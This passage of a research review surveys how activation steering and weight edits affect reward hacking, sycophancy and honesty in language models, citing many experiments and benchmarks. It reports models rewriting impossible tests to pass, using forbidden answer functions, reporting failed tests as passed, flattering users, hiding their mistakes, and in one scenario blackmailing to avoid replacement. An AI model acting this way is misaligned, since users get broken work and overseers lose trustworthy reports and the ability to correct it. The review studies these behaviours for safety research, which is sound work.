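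This resemblance is only suggestive, since the two teams used different versions of Qwen and different translation methods. But the same problem could also affect Meek and colleagues' results, because they counted a submission as honest if it followed the specification without a hack, and a model could do that while wrongly believing that its tests had passed.

### From coding to other tasks

Meek and colleagues also tried their vectors on 400 non-coding prompts from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of harmless tasks that a model can game. Qwen's activations had a different range on these prompts, so the researchers used 91 of them to choose new thresholds and strengths and kept the other 309 for the test.

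| Vector added | Hacked | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Averaged, −24 | 28% | 72% | 1% |
| Rules, 24 | 27% | 71% | 3% |
| Optimised for coding, 20 | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| Optimised to refuse hacks, 24 | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Optimised to refuse hacks, 28 | 6% | 83% | 11% |

The vectors from the coding experiment removed between a third and just under half of the hacking. The lowest rates came from new vectors trained on the same coding hacks but with different honest alternatives. In these alternatives, the model only refused to cheat, because the tasks here had nothing to submit. The averaged vector also had to be applied much more strongly than in coding, where a strength of −2 was enough to reduce hacking to 3%.

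The directions therefore carry over to some extent, but anyone steering a model on a new kind of task needs labelled examples of hacking from that task to set the steering strength. GLM-5, the language model that had labelled the original hacking sentences, also graded these answers. If GLM-5 misidentifies hacking in some consistent way, the vectors could encode the same error and the grades would not reveal it. The researchers tested only one model, and five of the 24 transcripts they used for the averaged vector contained no sentence labelled as hacking. They report no comparison with written rules on the non-coding prompts, so it is unclear whether steering would work better there.

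### Steering against pressure

The direction for a task going badly tests more directly whether pressure leads to cheating, because Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built it from everyday stories that contained no cheating. To check that it tracked failure, they first told models that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. Activation along the direction rose with N until about ten failures, but did not rise in the same way with M.

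The activation also rose during real attempts at a task. In ImpossibleBench runs where Qwen3.6-27B eventually cheated, it grew from 3.8% to 6.1% of the residual stream's size over the ten turns before the model first changed the tests. In runs without cheating, it rose only 0.2 percentage points. By the end of the cheating runs, the activation had dropped to 0.8%, about the same as on solvable tasks, while in runs that failed honestly it was still 5.6%. No particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated.

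Steering could make Qwen cheat less or more often. At a strength of 0.25, subtracting the steering direction cut cheating from 97% to 39% on one task, and adding it raised cheating from 41% to 87% on another. Qwen identified the tests as impossible to satisfy in both cases, but steering changed how long it kept looking for an honest solution.

The runs that cheated on the first task did so at a median of turn 45 without steering and turn 62 with the direction subtracted. The other steered runs kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit. Steering seems to have changed the pressure on Qwen without changing its goal, since Qwen was still trying to make the tests pass. Qwen might have cheated in some of the runs that reached the limit if it had been allowed more submissions, so a longer test could show a smaller benefit.

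The researchers then split the direction into a mixture of emotions, closest to desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, and a remainder that seemed mostly to describe the state of the task. Subtracting the emotional part alone, at the same strength as before, reduced cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder reduced it only to 70%. A representation resembling distress therefore seems to influence cheating more than a representation of the task going badly.

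Qwen cheated in 97% of unsteered runs despite being told not to modify the tests, so steering did work better than a simple instruction here. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did not compare steering with detailed rules like those that worked so well for Meek and colleagues. The steering was also about ten times as strong as the natural rise in this state before a hack, so ordinary changes in the state probably explain only part of the cheating without steering.

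### Desperation in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, and found a vector for each emotion. They then gave the model coding tasks with impossible requirements. One task was to add up a list of numbers within a time limit that no general solution could meet. All the test lists shared a mathematical property, and Claude used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists.

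Activation along the desperation vector rose after each failure, spiked when Claude considered cheating and fell once the shortcut worked. Steering towards desperation increased reward hacking, and steering towards calm reduced it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase from 5% to 70%. It also reports that the same kind of steering raised blackmail from 22% to 72% in separate scenarios where an early version of the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced.

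Jhaveri and colleagues argue that this steering changes neither the model's goals nor its understanding of the situation, so neither can explain the extra cheating. If they are right, choosing an acceptable goal for a model would not be enough to prevent reward hacking, because the model could still cheat under pressure, and the developer would have to control that pressure too.

But it's hard to be sure that steering leaves the model's understanding unchanged. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude away from calm, for example, it described its options in one response as blackmail or death. This could reflect panic about the same facts or a changed belief about what was at stake. Reducing a negative emotion can also make the model less safe. Steering against nervousness increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed the model's hesitation.

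Pressure can also affect behaviour without steering. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model became more likely to break rules, and it read an answer key 38 percentage points more often. The link between pressure and cheating is therefore less likely to be just a side effect of pushing activations to unusual values.

Developers wouldn't always be able to detect this pressure by reading what a model writes. Anthropic found that steering towards desperation sometimes increased cheating while Claude's written reasoning remained calm and methodical. Anthropic's account compares the effects of steering along different emotions, but it doesn't compare steering with giving the model an instruction, so it doesn't show whether a calm vector would reduce hacking more than a good prompt.

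### Why a hack rate of zero is not honesty

A model usually has to notice that its honest work has failed before it has any reason to cheat. The hack rate $H$ is then roughly

$$H = n \times c$$

where $n$ is the share of runs in which the model notices the failure, and $c$ is the share of those runs in which it goes on to cheat. A better aim or less pressure would reduce $c$. But an edit can also improve the score by reducing $n$. Suppose a model notices every failure and cheats 97% of the time. If an edit makes it notice only one failure in ten, the hack rate falls to about 10%, although the model is just as willing to cheat as before.

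Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' strongest steering against task badness appears to have done something like this, since Qwen stopped cheating but often reported failed tests as passed. In one reply, it found the "F" that marks a failure in the testing tool's output and took it as confirmation of a pass.

An honest agent would detect that the tests had failed, leave them unchanged and tell the user. Qwen left the tests unchanged but didn't detect the failure or tell the user. For the user, the result is much the same as a hack, because the code fails its tests and the model reports that it passes.

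Ordinary benchmarks barely showed this damage. Besides the drop on GSM8K, Qwen lost 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but its scores for following instructions and declining unanswerable questions stayed stable. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues recommend testing such edits on tasks where success depends on noticing failure. Steering against desperation caused similar damage at high strengths, so the problem isn't specific to their vector.

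Steering along the direction that Jiang and colleagues found for being on the right track can also weaken a model's self-checking. Steering Qwen3-8B towards high values made it check its working less and made it more likely to predict that an unfinished mathematics answer would be correct, even though it had no new evidence about the answer.

The value and task badness directions may be unrelated, even though high value sounds like the opposite of task badness. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value direction in Qwen3.6-27B and found that it had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with their task badness direction. Their rebuilt version was less accurate than the original, so the comparison may have missed some overlap. If the directions are separate, an edit that avoids one could still weaken a model's ability to notice its mistakes.

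### Results in other models

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues repeated their experiment with two other open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, and built a new direction for each. The benefit was less consistent than in Qwen.

| Model and task | Hack rate without steering | Task badness subtracted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, impossible tests | 97% | 39% | About the same as without steering |
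| GPT-OSS-20B, forbidden answer function | 18.7% | 4.0% | 18.7% and 0.7%, for two directions |
| Gemma-4-31B, impossible tests | 42% | 20% | No significant change |
| Gemma-4-31B, competitor's report | 35% | 32% | 44% |

GPT-OSS had a difficult but solvable programming problem and access to a forbidden function that returned the answer. Subtracting the task badness direction reduced its use of the function, but one of the two random directions reduced it more. That random direction made the model write about three times as much and solve the problem honestly in 60% of runs. A fall in cheating therefore doesn't show that the editor found a direction specific to pressure. Disturbing the model in a way that makes it reason for longer may be enough to reduce cheating.

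In GPT-OSS, activation along the direction was higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, but it did not distinguish cheating from honest failure. Adding the direction did not increase cheating, perhaps because activation was already high in failing runs. The researchers note that GPT-OSS submits answers almost continually with little reasoning, while Qwen reasons at length, but they don't know whether this explains why the direction was related to cheating differently in the two models.

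On the impossible tests, steering in either direction changed Gemma's behaviour much as it changed Qwen's, but the effect was smaller. Steering Gemma had no significant effect on CheatBench, where an agent has to write a report for a client. A reviewer rejects every version and tells the agent where to find a competitor's report, and the agent cheats if it opens that report and copies or adapts it. The instructions don't clearly forbid this, and Gemma's reasoning showed no clear sign that it considered this wrong.

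The researchers suggest that task badness influences cheating only when a model knows it is breaking a rule. If so, steering against pressure would do little to reduce specification gaming caused by unclear instructions. In this case, a sentence forbidding use of the competitor's report would be a more obvious remedy, though the researchers did not test one.

### The cost to honest solutions

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a UC San Diego thesis, shows that steering can have large downsides. It tests a coding model on 103 tasks from ImpossibleBench, subtracting a cheating direction either only while the model reads the prompt or throughout the process.

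| When steering applies | Cheated | Solved legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| While reading the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Steering throughout removed most of the cheating, but for every 100 tasks, it prevented about seven cheats and lost about ten legitimate solutions. A developer whose model rarely cheats might be better off without it. The loss of legitimate solutions was much larger than in the experiments by Meek and colleagues, where several settings stopped almost all hacking with little change in the solve rate. In the thesis, steering had to act on several layers at once to suppress cheating effectively, whereas Meek and colleagues needed only one, so the two edits may have affected the models very differently.

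On the tasks where the model cheated most, steering only on the prompt eliminated cheating, but the legitimate solve rate was 31.3%. Steering throughout resulted in a cheating rate of 6.3% and a legitimate solve rate of 50%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 16 tasks, in which case the two methods would differ by one case of cheating and three legitimate solutions.

The thesis suggests that a model mostly commits to cheating as it reads the prompt, because steering at that stage was enough to have an effect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, an ICML 2026 paper, offers some support from models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Steering on the prompt gave a better combination of hack rate and accuracy than steering on the response. Transferring prompt activations from one model to another could also transfer hacking or reduce it.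 (The paper's main proposal is a constraint during training.)

This seems to conflict with the gradual build-up of pressure that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues saw in Qwen, but both could influence cheating. The way a model represents a task at the start could determine whether cheating is an option, and repeated failure could make the model more likely to take that option later.

If the initial representation matters most, steering would act on the same thing that a written instruction changes. Neither the thesis's summary nor the ICML paper's reports a comparison between the two. The comparison matters especially for the thesis, where steering lost almost half of the legitimate solutions, because a prompt that reduced cheating without that loss would be the better choice.

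## Does steering reduce sycophancy and dishonesty?

Steering can make a model agree with its users less often, but this doesn't necessarily make it more truthful. A model that agrees with a user may well be right, whereas one that rewrites a test file to get a pass has almost always done something wrong. "Yes, that's correct" can be flattery or an accurate answer, depending on what the user said, so a direction that contrasts agreement with disagreement may suppress accurate answers as well as flattery.

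Suppose 100 users each make a claim, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. A developer then steers the model against agreement.

| Case | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| User right, model agrees (correct) | 76 | 57 |
| User right, model disagrees (wrong) | 4 | 23 |
| User wrong, model agrees (flattery) | 12 | 4 |
| User wrong, model disagrees (correct) | 8 | 16 |
| Total correct | 84 | 73 |

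Flattery falls by two thirds, but the model also contradicts 19 more users who were right, so its overall accuracy falls from 84% to 73%. A benchmark in which every user is wrong would show only accuracy rising from 40% to 80%.

Ordinary training has the same problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on examples in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The models also learn to confirm wrong answers. "Confirm what is true" and "confirm what the user says" fit these examples equally well, just as both of the CoinRun agent's possible goals fit its training.

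### Where sycophancy comes from

The hope that goal selection would prevent sycophancy rests partly on the idea that models learn sycophancy from people's ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, and ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every copy.

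Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy came from earlier training, in which the models learned to predict text and then to imitate example conversations.

If larger models are similar, most sycophancy would remain after repairing a biased reward model or replacing ratings with goal selection. Editing the finished model could still help, because it doesn't depend on where the sycophancy came from. But outcome-based feedback may still contribute to the problem. OLMo 3 matched users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training, and 93.5% after a further stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

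### Contrastive activation addition

Much of the work on steering sycophancy builds on contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which one answer matched the user's stated view. They ran the model on each question twice, once ending with the letter of the matching answer and once with the other letter, and computed a steering vector as the difference between the mean activations at those letters. Because only the letter changes within a pair, the subject of the question should mostly cancel out. They then added or subtracted this vector at every token after the user's prompt.

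They also compared steering with fine-tuning on the non-sycophantic answers. The table shows Llama 2 7B Chat's average probability of choosing the sycophantic answer and GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 10, of how sycophantic its free-form answers were.

| Method | Multiple choice | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Vector subtracted | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.29 | 0.58 |
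| Fine-tuning, vector subtracted | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Fine-tuning worked much better on questions like those in training but had no effect on free-form answers, while steering helped with both. This is some evidence that steering generalizes better, although the free-form ratings started so low that neither method could lower them much. The researchers also did not tune the settings for fine-tuning.

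In the larger 13B model, subtracting the vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic choice from 0.63 to 0.56. A short instruction to think independently and be truthful lowered it to 0.60, and using both lowered it to 0.55. But adding the vector also lowered it to 0.60, although adding a vector that represented only sycophancy should have raised it. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from removing sycophancy.

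The 13B model showed little sign of becoming more accurate. Subtracting the vector raised its average probability of a correct answer from 0.60 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.58 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### What happens when the user is right

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested both sides of 25 topics, for example by telling the model in one conversation that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round. Some topics were matters of taste. If a model agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, it is probably just agreeing with the user. A model that agrees with only one side may have a stable preference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually rejected the opposite claim.

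Buchan built a vector from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing, and added it to the model's activations.

| Type of statement | Agreement before steering | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Topics where the model agreed with both sides | 93% | Fell by 89% |
| True statements of settled fact | 96% | Fell by 14% |
| False statements of settled fact | Below 6% | No change |

The vector affected empty agreement far more than factual agreement, so it did more than push the model towards "no". But steering only worsened the model's answers on settled facts, because the model already rejected almost all the false statements without steering, and with it became less willing to confirm that the Earth is round or that vaccines don't cause autism.

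The sycophancy also depended heavily on the prompt, which had told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt and no steering, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time. Steering under that prompt, at half the strength, had little sycophancy left to remove, and it cut the model's agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

The model's activations differed between the two kinds of agreement, but Buchan's vector overlapped about equally with both. A probe might therefore detect a difference that steering with this vector can't use. The result comes from one small model, and on Mistral-7B the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

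Other reports of success are hard to interpret without a similar test. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations and brought very different starting rates down to a similar level. The paper interprets this as a state in which the model defers much less to authority. That would be useful when the authority is wrong but could be harmful when it is right.

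### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Building a more selective vector requires a better contrast. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion, so that any agreement with a false claim would not come from ignorance.

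In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction was nearly unrelated to either at every layer. The change in similarity between layers may help explain Buchan's result, because Buchan's vector acted at layer 8 of a different model, where the two kinds of agreement may not yet have fully separated.

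Steering Qwen3-30B along the false-agreement direction changed false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers and the other behaviours by an average of at most about 1 point. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering along the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

However, the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims in these tests, so the researchers could only show that steering can increase such agreement. On a harder set of questions, not filtered for what the model knew, the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs. The false-agreement direction still affected false agreement 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour. This shows that steering can target sycophancy fairly precisely, but not that subtracting the direction makes a sycophantic model accurate.

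The praise direction may also miss the most common kind of flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues added compliments such as "You are fantastic" to the model's answers, but *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. To exaggerate less, a model has to judge the work more accurately, not just leave out compliments.

Sycophantic agreement alone may need more than one steering direction. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the direction for giving in on a fact with the direction for adopting a user's opinion. The two were similar in Gemma-3-12B (cosine similarity 0.84) but nearly unrelated in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). In Llama, a single combined vector could reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14%, while two vectors with separate strengths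 reduced them to 9% and 7%.

Some models may have no useful direction in the residual stream. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no such direction for giving in to pushback. It also describes an earlier result from *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), in which probes could detect sycophancy in several parts of a model, but steering worked only on a small set of attention heads, which move information between tokens.

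### Borrowing a sceptic

Steering can also reduce agreement with the user without any examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used vectors from a public library, each of which captures how a model's activations change when it plays a particular role. The researchers steered two models towards the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate roles, and measured how strongly each model preferred the answer that matched the user's view on philosophical questions.

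On average, the three role vectors produced 68% of CAA's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen3 32B, even though they were nearly unrelated to the CAA vector. Random vectors barely affected Gemma, but they also reduced sycophancy on average in Qwen, so some of the role vectors' effect there may be what any disturbance of that size would produce.

Philosophical questions rarely have an agreed answer, so agreeing less on them isn't evidence that a model is more truthful. Kelkar and colleagues therefore gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. It answered all 16 correctly whether it was steered towards Skeptic, steered towards Judge, or not steered. The test rules out severe damage but couldn't show an improvement. In one example, Qwen corrected a false claim with and without steering, and the Skeptic vector only changed the tone, making Qwen open with "I must respectfully disagree".

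### Steering with weight arithmetic

Weight arithmetic changes the model's parameters instead of its activations. In its basic form, which *WAQS* (2026) describes, an editor subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, then adds or subtracts the difference. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use a contrast between two fine-tuned copies. To reduce sycophancy, one copy learns from candid replies and the other from sycophantic ones:

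$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + k\,(\theta_{\text{candid}} - \theta_{\text{sycophantic}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $k$ for the strength of the edit. Changes that both copies share, such as learning the format of the examples, should cancel out. Fierro and Roger concluded that, before it damaged the model's general abilities, this edit often carried over to new situations better than activation steering did.

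One possible reason is that the effect of a weight edit can depend on the input. Changing one of the network's matrices by $\Delta W$ changes that matrix's output by $\Delta W h$, where $h$ is the current activation. If true and false claims produce different activations, a weight edit could change the model's response to false claims without changing its response to true ones. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to both activations, though later layers may still react differently to them, as they seem to have done in Buchan's experiment.

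*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that steering and fine-tuning can produce different functions, and reports that training both together outperformed either alone. *First-Order Steering* (2026) converts a weight change into an approximate steering vector, aiming for some of the benefits of weight edits without changing the weights. Its vectors controlled combinations of behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods did, which could matter if agreement and praise need separate corrections.

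Weight arithmetic still depends on the examples. If every user in the candid examples is wrong, the examples fit "correct mistakes" and "contradict the user" equally well, and the difference in weights could encode either.

### A direction for honesty

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) targeted honesty instead of agreement. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw during a code review, and the affected user asked about it. They instructed the model to report truthfully in one version and to deflect in the other. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the activations from honest and dishonest replies, which gave them both a direction and a boundary between the two kinds of activation.

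They compared three ways to steer with this direction. The simplest adds a fixed amount to every token. The other two are selective and change a token only if its projection $\rho$ is below the boundary $m$. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves it to a target $s$ among the honest examples. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection moves it across the boundary by an amount that depends on how far below it was:

$$\rho_{\text{target}} = s, \qquad \rho_{\text{mirror}} = \rho + 2\alpha(m - \rho)$$

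The second method produces an exact mirror image when $\alpha = 1$ and pushes further at higher values. The table uses invented numbers, with $m = 2$, $s = 6$ and $\alpha = 4$.

| Projection before | Fixed addition of 4 | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest side) | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 (just below the boundary) | 5.9 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 1 (clearly below) | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Both selective methods leave the first token unchanged. They differ most on the second, which the target method moves a long way and the mirror method barely moves. This difference matters because many tokens in ordinary text fell near or below the honesty boundary in Llama-3.3-70B, even though they were not dishonest.

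The researchers then tested the same direction on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. They also tested it on a copy of Llama with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples (here, risky financial advice) makes a model behave badly in many other areas. The last column shows the original model's accuracy on MMLU.

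| Method | Honesty on MASK | Honesty on MASK, misaligned copy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 46.2% | 82.2% |
| Fixed addition | 77.1% | Not reported | About 69% |
| Target method | 81.2% | 79.4% | 65.8% |
| Mirror method | 75.5% | 74.6% | 78.9% |

The target method produced the highest honesty scores in Llama but lowered its MMLU score by about 16 points. The mirror method scored five or six points lower on honesty but preserved most of the model's knowledge, so it looks like the better choice for Llama. In Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved general abilities.

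These gains are unlikely to come from a lucky choice of settings. The researchers searched across 80 layers and up to seven strengths per method using their own scenarios, then kept the same settings for MASK.

### Honesty without better aims

MASK measures whether a model says what it believes, not whether its beliefs are true. It also puts the model under pressure to lie, so a vector that made the model better at resisting pressure in general would also raise its score. Other tests make it less likely that this fully explains the improvement. In Among Us, a game in which "impostors" have to deceive the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The mirror method's result is better evidence of honesty, because the target method damaged general abilities, which could also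 have made the impostors play badly.

The direction also helped an investigating agent uncover 83% to 91% of the behaviours that developers had trained models to hide, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Steering with the honesty vector from *AuditBench* (2026), the benchmark that supplied these models, had uncovered only 35% to 39%. That vector came from a single pair of contrasting replies, so the gap suggests that the examples used to build a vector matter, although Herbster and colleagues also changed the steering method.

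Steering made the misaligned copy more honest but only partly corrected its other behaviour. The harmful training had raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and steering reduced this to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method. After steering, its honesty on MASK was well above the 56.3% it had scored before the harmful training. The edit seems to have made the model more open without removing whatever produced the harmful answers, and a supporter of goal selection would need it to do both.

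In the researchers' own scenarios, steering was also less effective than instructing the model to be truthful. Llama's honesty score was 24 out of 100 when it was instructed to deflect, and steering raised this to between 62 and 77. Instructing it to be truthful, without steering, gave a score of 93. Steering is therefore most useful when the developer can't control the instructions or can't trust the model to follow them.

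### How to tell truthfulness from disagreement

None of these experiments clearly shows that steering made a sycophantic model better at telling true claims from false ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's judgement from their readiness to say yes, offers a way to measure this. If $H$ is the share of true claims the model agrees with and $F$ is the share of false ones, its ability to tell them apart is

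$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. In the example with 100 users, $H$ fell from 95% to 71% and $F$ fell from 60% to 20%, but $d'$ was about 1.4 both times. The model had become less willing to agree and no better at judging claims. If $F$ had fallen to 20% while $H$ stayed at 95%, $d'$ would have risen to about 2.5. In Buchan's test on settled facts, agreement with true statements fell while agreement with false ones stayed the same, which means that $d'$ got worse.

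A test of sycophancy should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* counts only cases where a user's challenge makes a model abandon a correct answer, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) adds the opposite test, in which a user tentatively suggests the right answer to each of 1,000 questions that a model got wrong. A Qwen model trained with the paper's method accepted 79.6% of these corrections, more than with any other method tested, and the method also reduced sycophancy. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce sycophancy without making a model reject correct suggestions, and steering should have to pass the same test.

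Evasive answers need their own grading category. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) have one for replies that change the subject or refuse to answer, so a model can't get credit for correcting a user when it has only avoided the question. Asking each question without any user opinion, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* does, also helps. If steering lowers accuracy on these questions too, it has damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning as well as reducing its willingness to agree.

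Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction would be a good candidate for these tests because they built it from examples of admitting and hiding mistakes rather than agreeing and disagreeing. They list sycophancy as future work.

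## How far steering generalises and what it costs

A steering experiment shows that a vector worked on certain inputs, in one version of a model, for the behaviours the researchers measured. A developer who relies on the vector also needs it to work on new inputs, keep working after further training, and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. That last requirement is hard to confirm because nobody can test everything.

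### Inputs that move the wrong way

Researchers usually report the average effect of steering, which can hide inputs on which a vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study the effect input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets on subjects such as sycophancy, corrigibility and personality. They tested the vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, both far weaker than current models.

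For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that showed the target behaviour, $y_+$, over the opposite answer, $y_-$:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-)$$

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting its scores into probabilities. The researchers measured $m$ at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line through the results, and called its slope steerability. With a slope of 1, one unit of steering would move an evenly balanced choice to 73% in favour of the target answer. A negative slope means the vector does the opposite of what the editor wanted.

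In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope. Suppose the slope is +2 for 60 questions out of 100 and −1 for the other 40. The average is +0.8, which looks like a moderate success, even though steering makes the model's behaviour worse on 40 questions.

Part of the problem came from the answer labels. The researchers had balanced their examples so that the target answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". The models were still easier to steer when the target answer had a particular label, and the favoured label changed from one dataset to another. In many datasets, most of the variation in how easily the models could be steered had some other cause that the researchers could not identify.

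They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, to see whether a vector built under one prompt would work under another. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt generally worked under the new ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though the effect was weaker on average. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the new prompt changed how the unsteered model behaved. This is a drawback for safety, because developers often want steering to work when a model departs from its usual behaviour.

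### Why some vectors are unreliable

A difference-in-means vector is an average, so it represents its example pairs well only if their differences point in similar directions. Suppose two pairs produce the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, their average is (1, 0), which points in the same direction as (3, 0), but each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to that average.

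Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), studied 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and found that this kind of agreement predicts how reliably a vector works. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Both checks use only activations, so a developer can reject a poor vector before scoring the model's behaviour, which removes one opportunity to tune an edit to a flawed score.

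Rewording the examples did little to improve steering. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, and they pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well overall. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

In other cases a useful vector exists, but averaging doesn't find it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares vectors extracted from examples with trained ones, on nine behaviours and 18 models. The extracted vectors came close to the trained ones only for writing in bullet points, where they scored 0.88 against 0.89. For writing in French, talking like a pirate and acting as a grumpy critic, they did no better than leaving the model unsteered, while the trained vectors scored between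 0.19 and 0.43. Both methods add fixed vectors to the model's activations, so the gap comes from how each method finds its vectors. Training may be necessary for some behaviours.

### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (2025) made it much harder to argue that steering is the better way to control a model. In this benchmark, a model has to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers while still following unrelated instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads fluently ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

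$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero. A model therefore can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question.

| Method | Steering score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

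A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to split a model's activations into thousands of separate features, some of which an editor can use as steering vectors. ReFT-r1 produced the best steering vectors, but it learns from answers that a model wrote when prompted to include the target concept, so its vectors partly reproduced the effect of prompting. Stronger steering also made the models worse at following instructions.

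Wu, Yu and colleagues later trained edits on preferences between answers (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025), which substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (July 2025) still judged that such methods lagged behind prompting. Researchers also disagree about how the weaker methods rank. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

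By May 2026, some steering methods had caught up with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a steering method to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations. It compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of steering a model's persona. The method still needs a good prompt to imitate, but the researchers could leave out training examples where the prompt had failed, which may make the method more reliable than the prompt.

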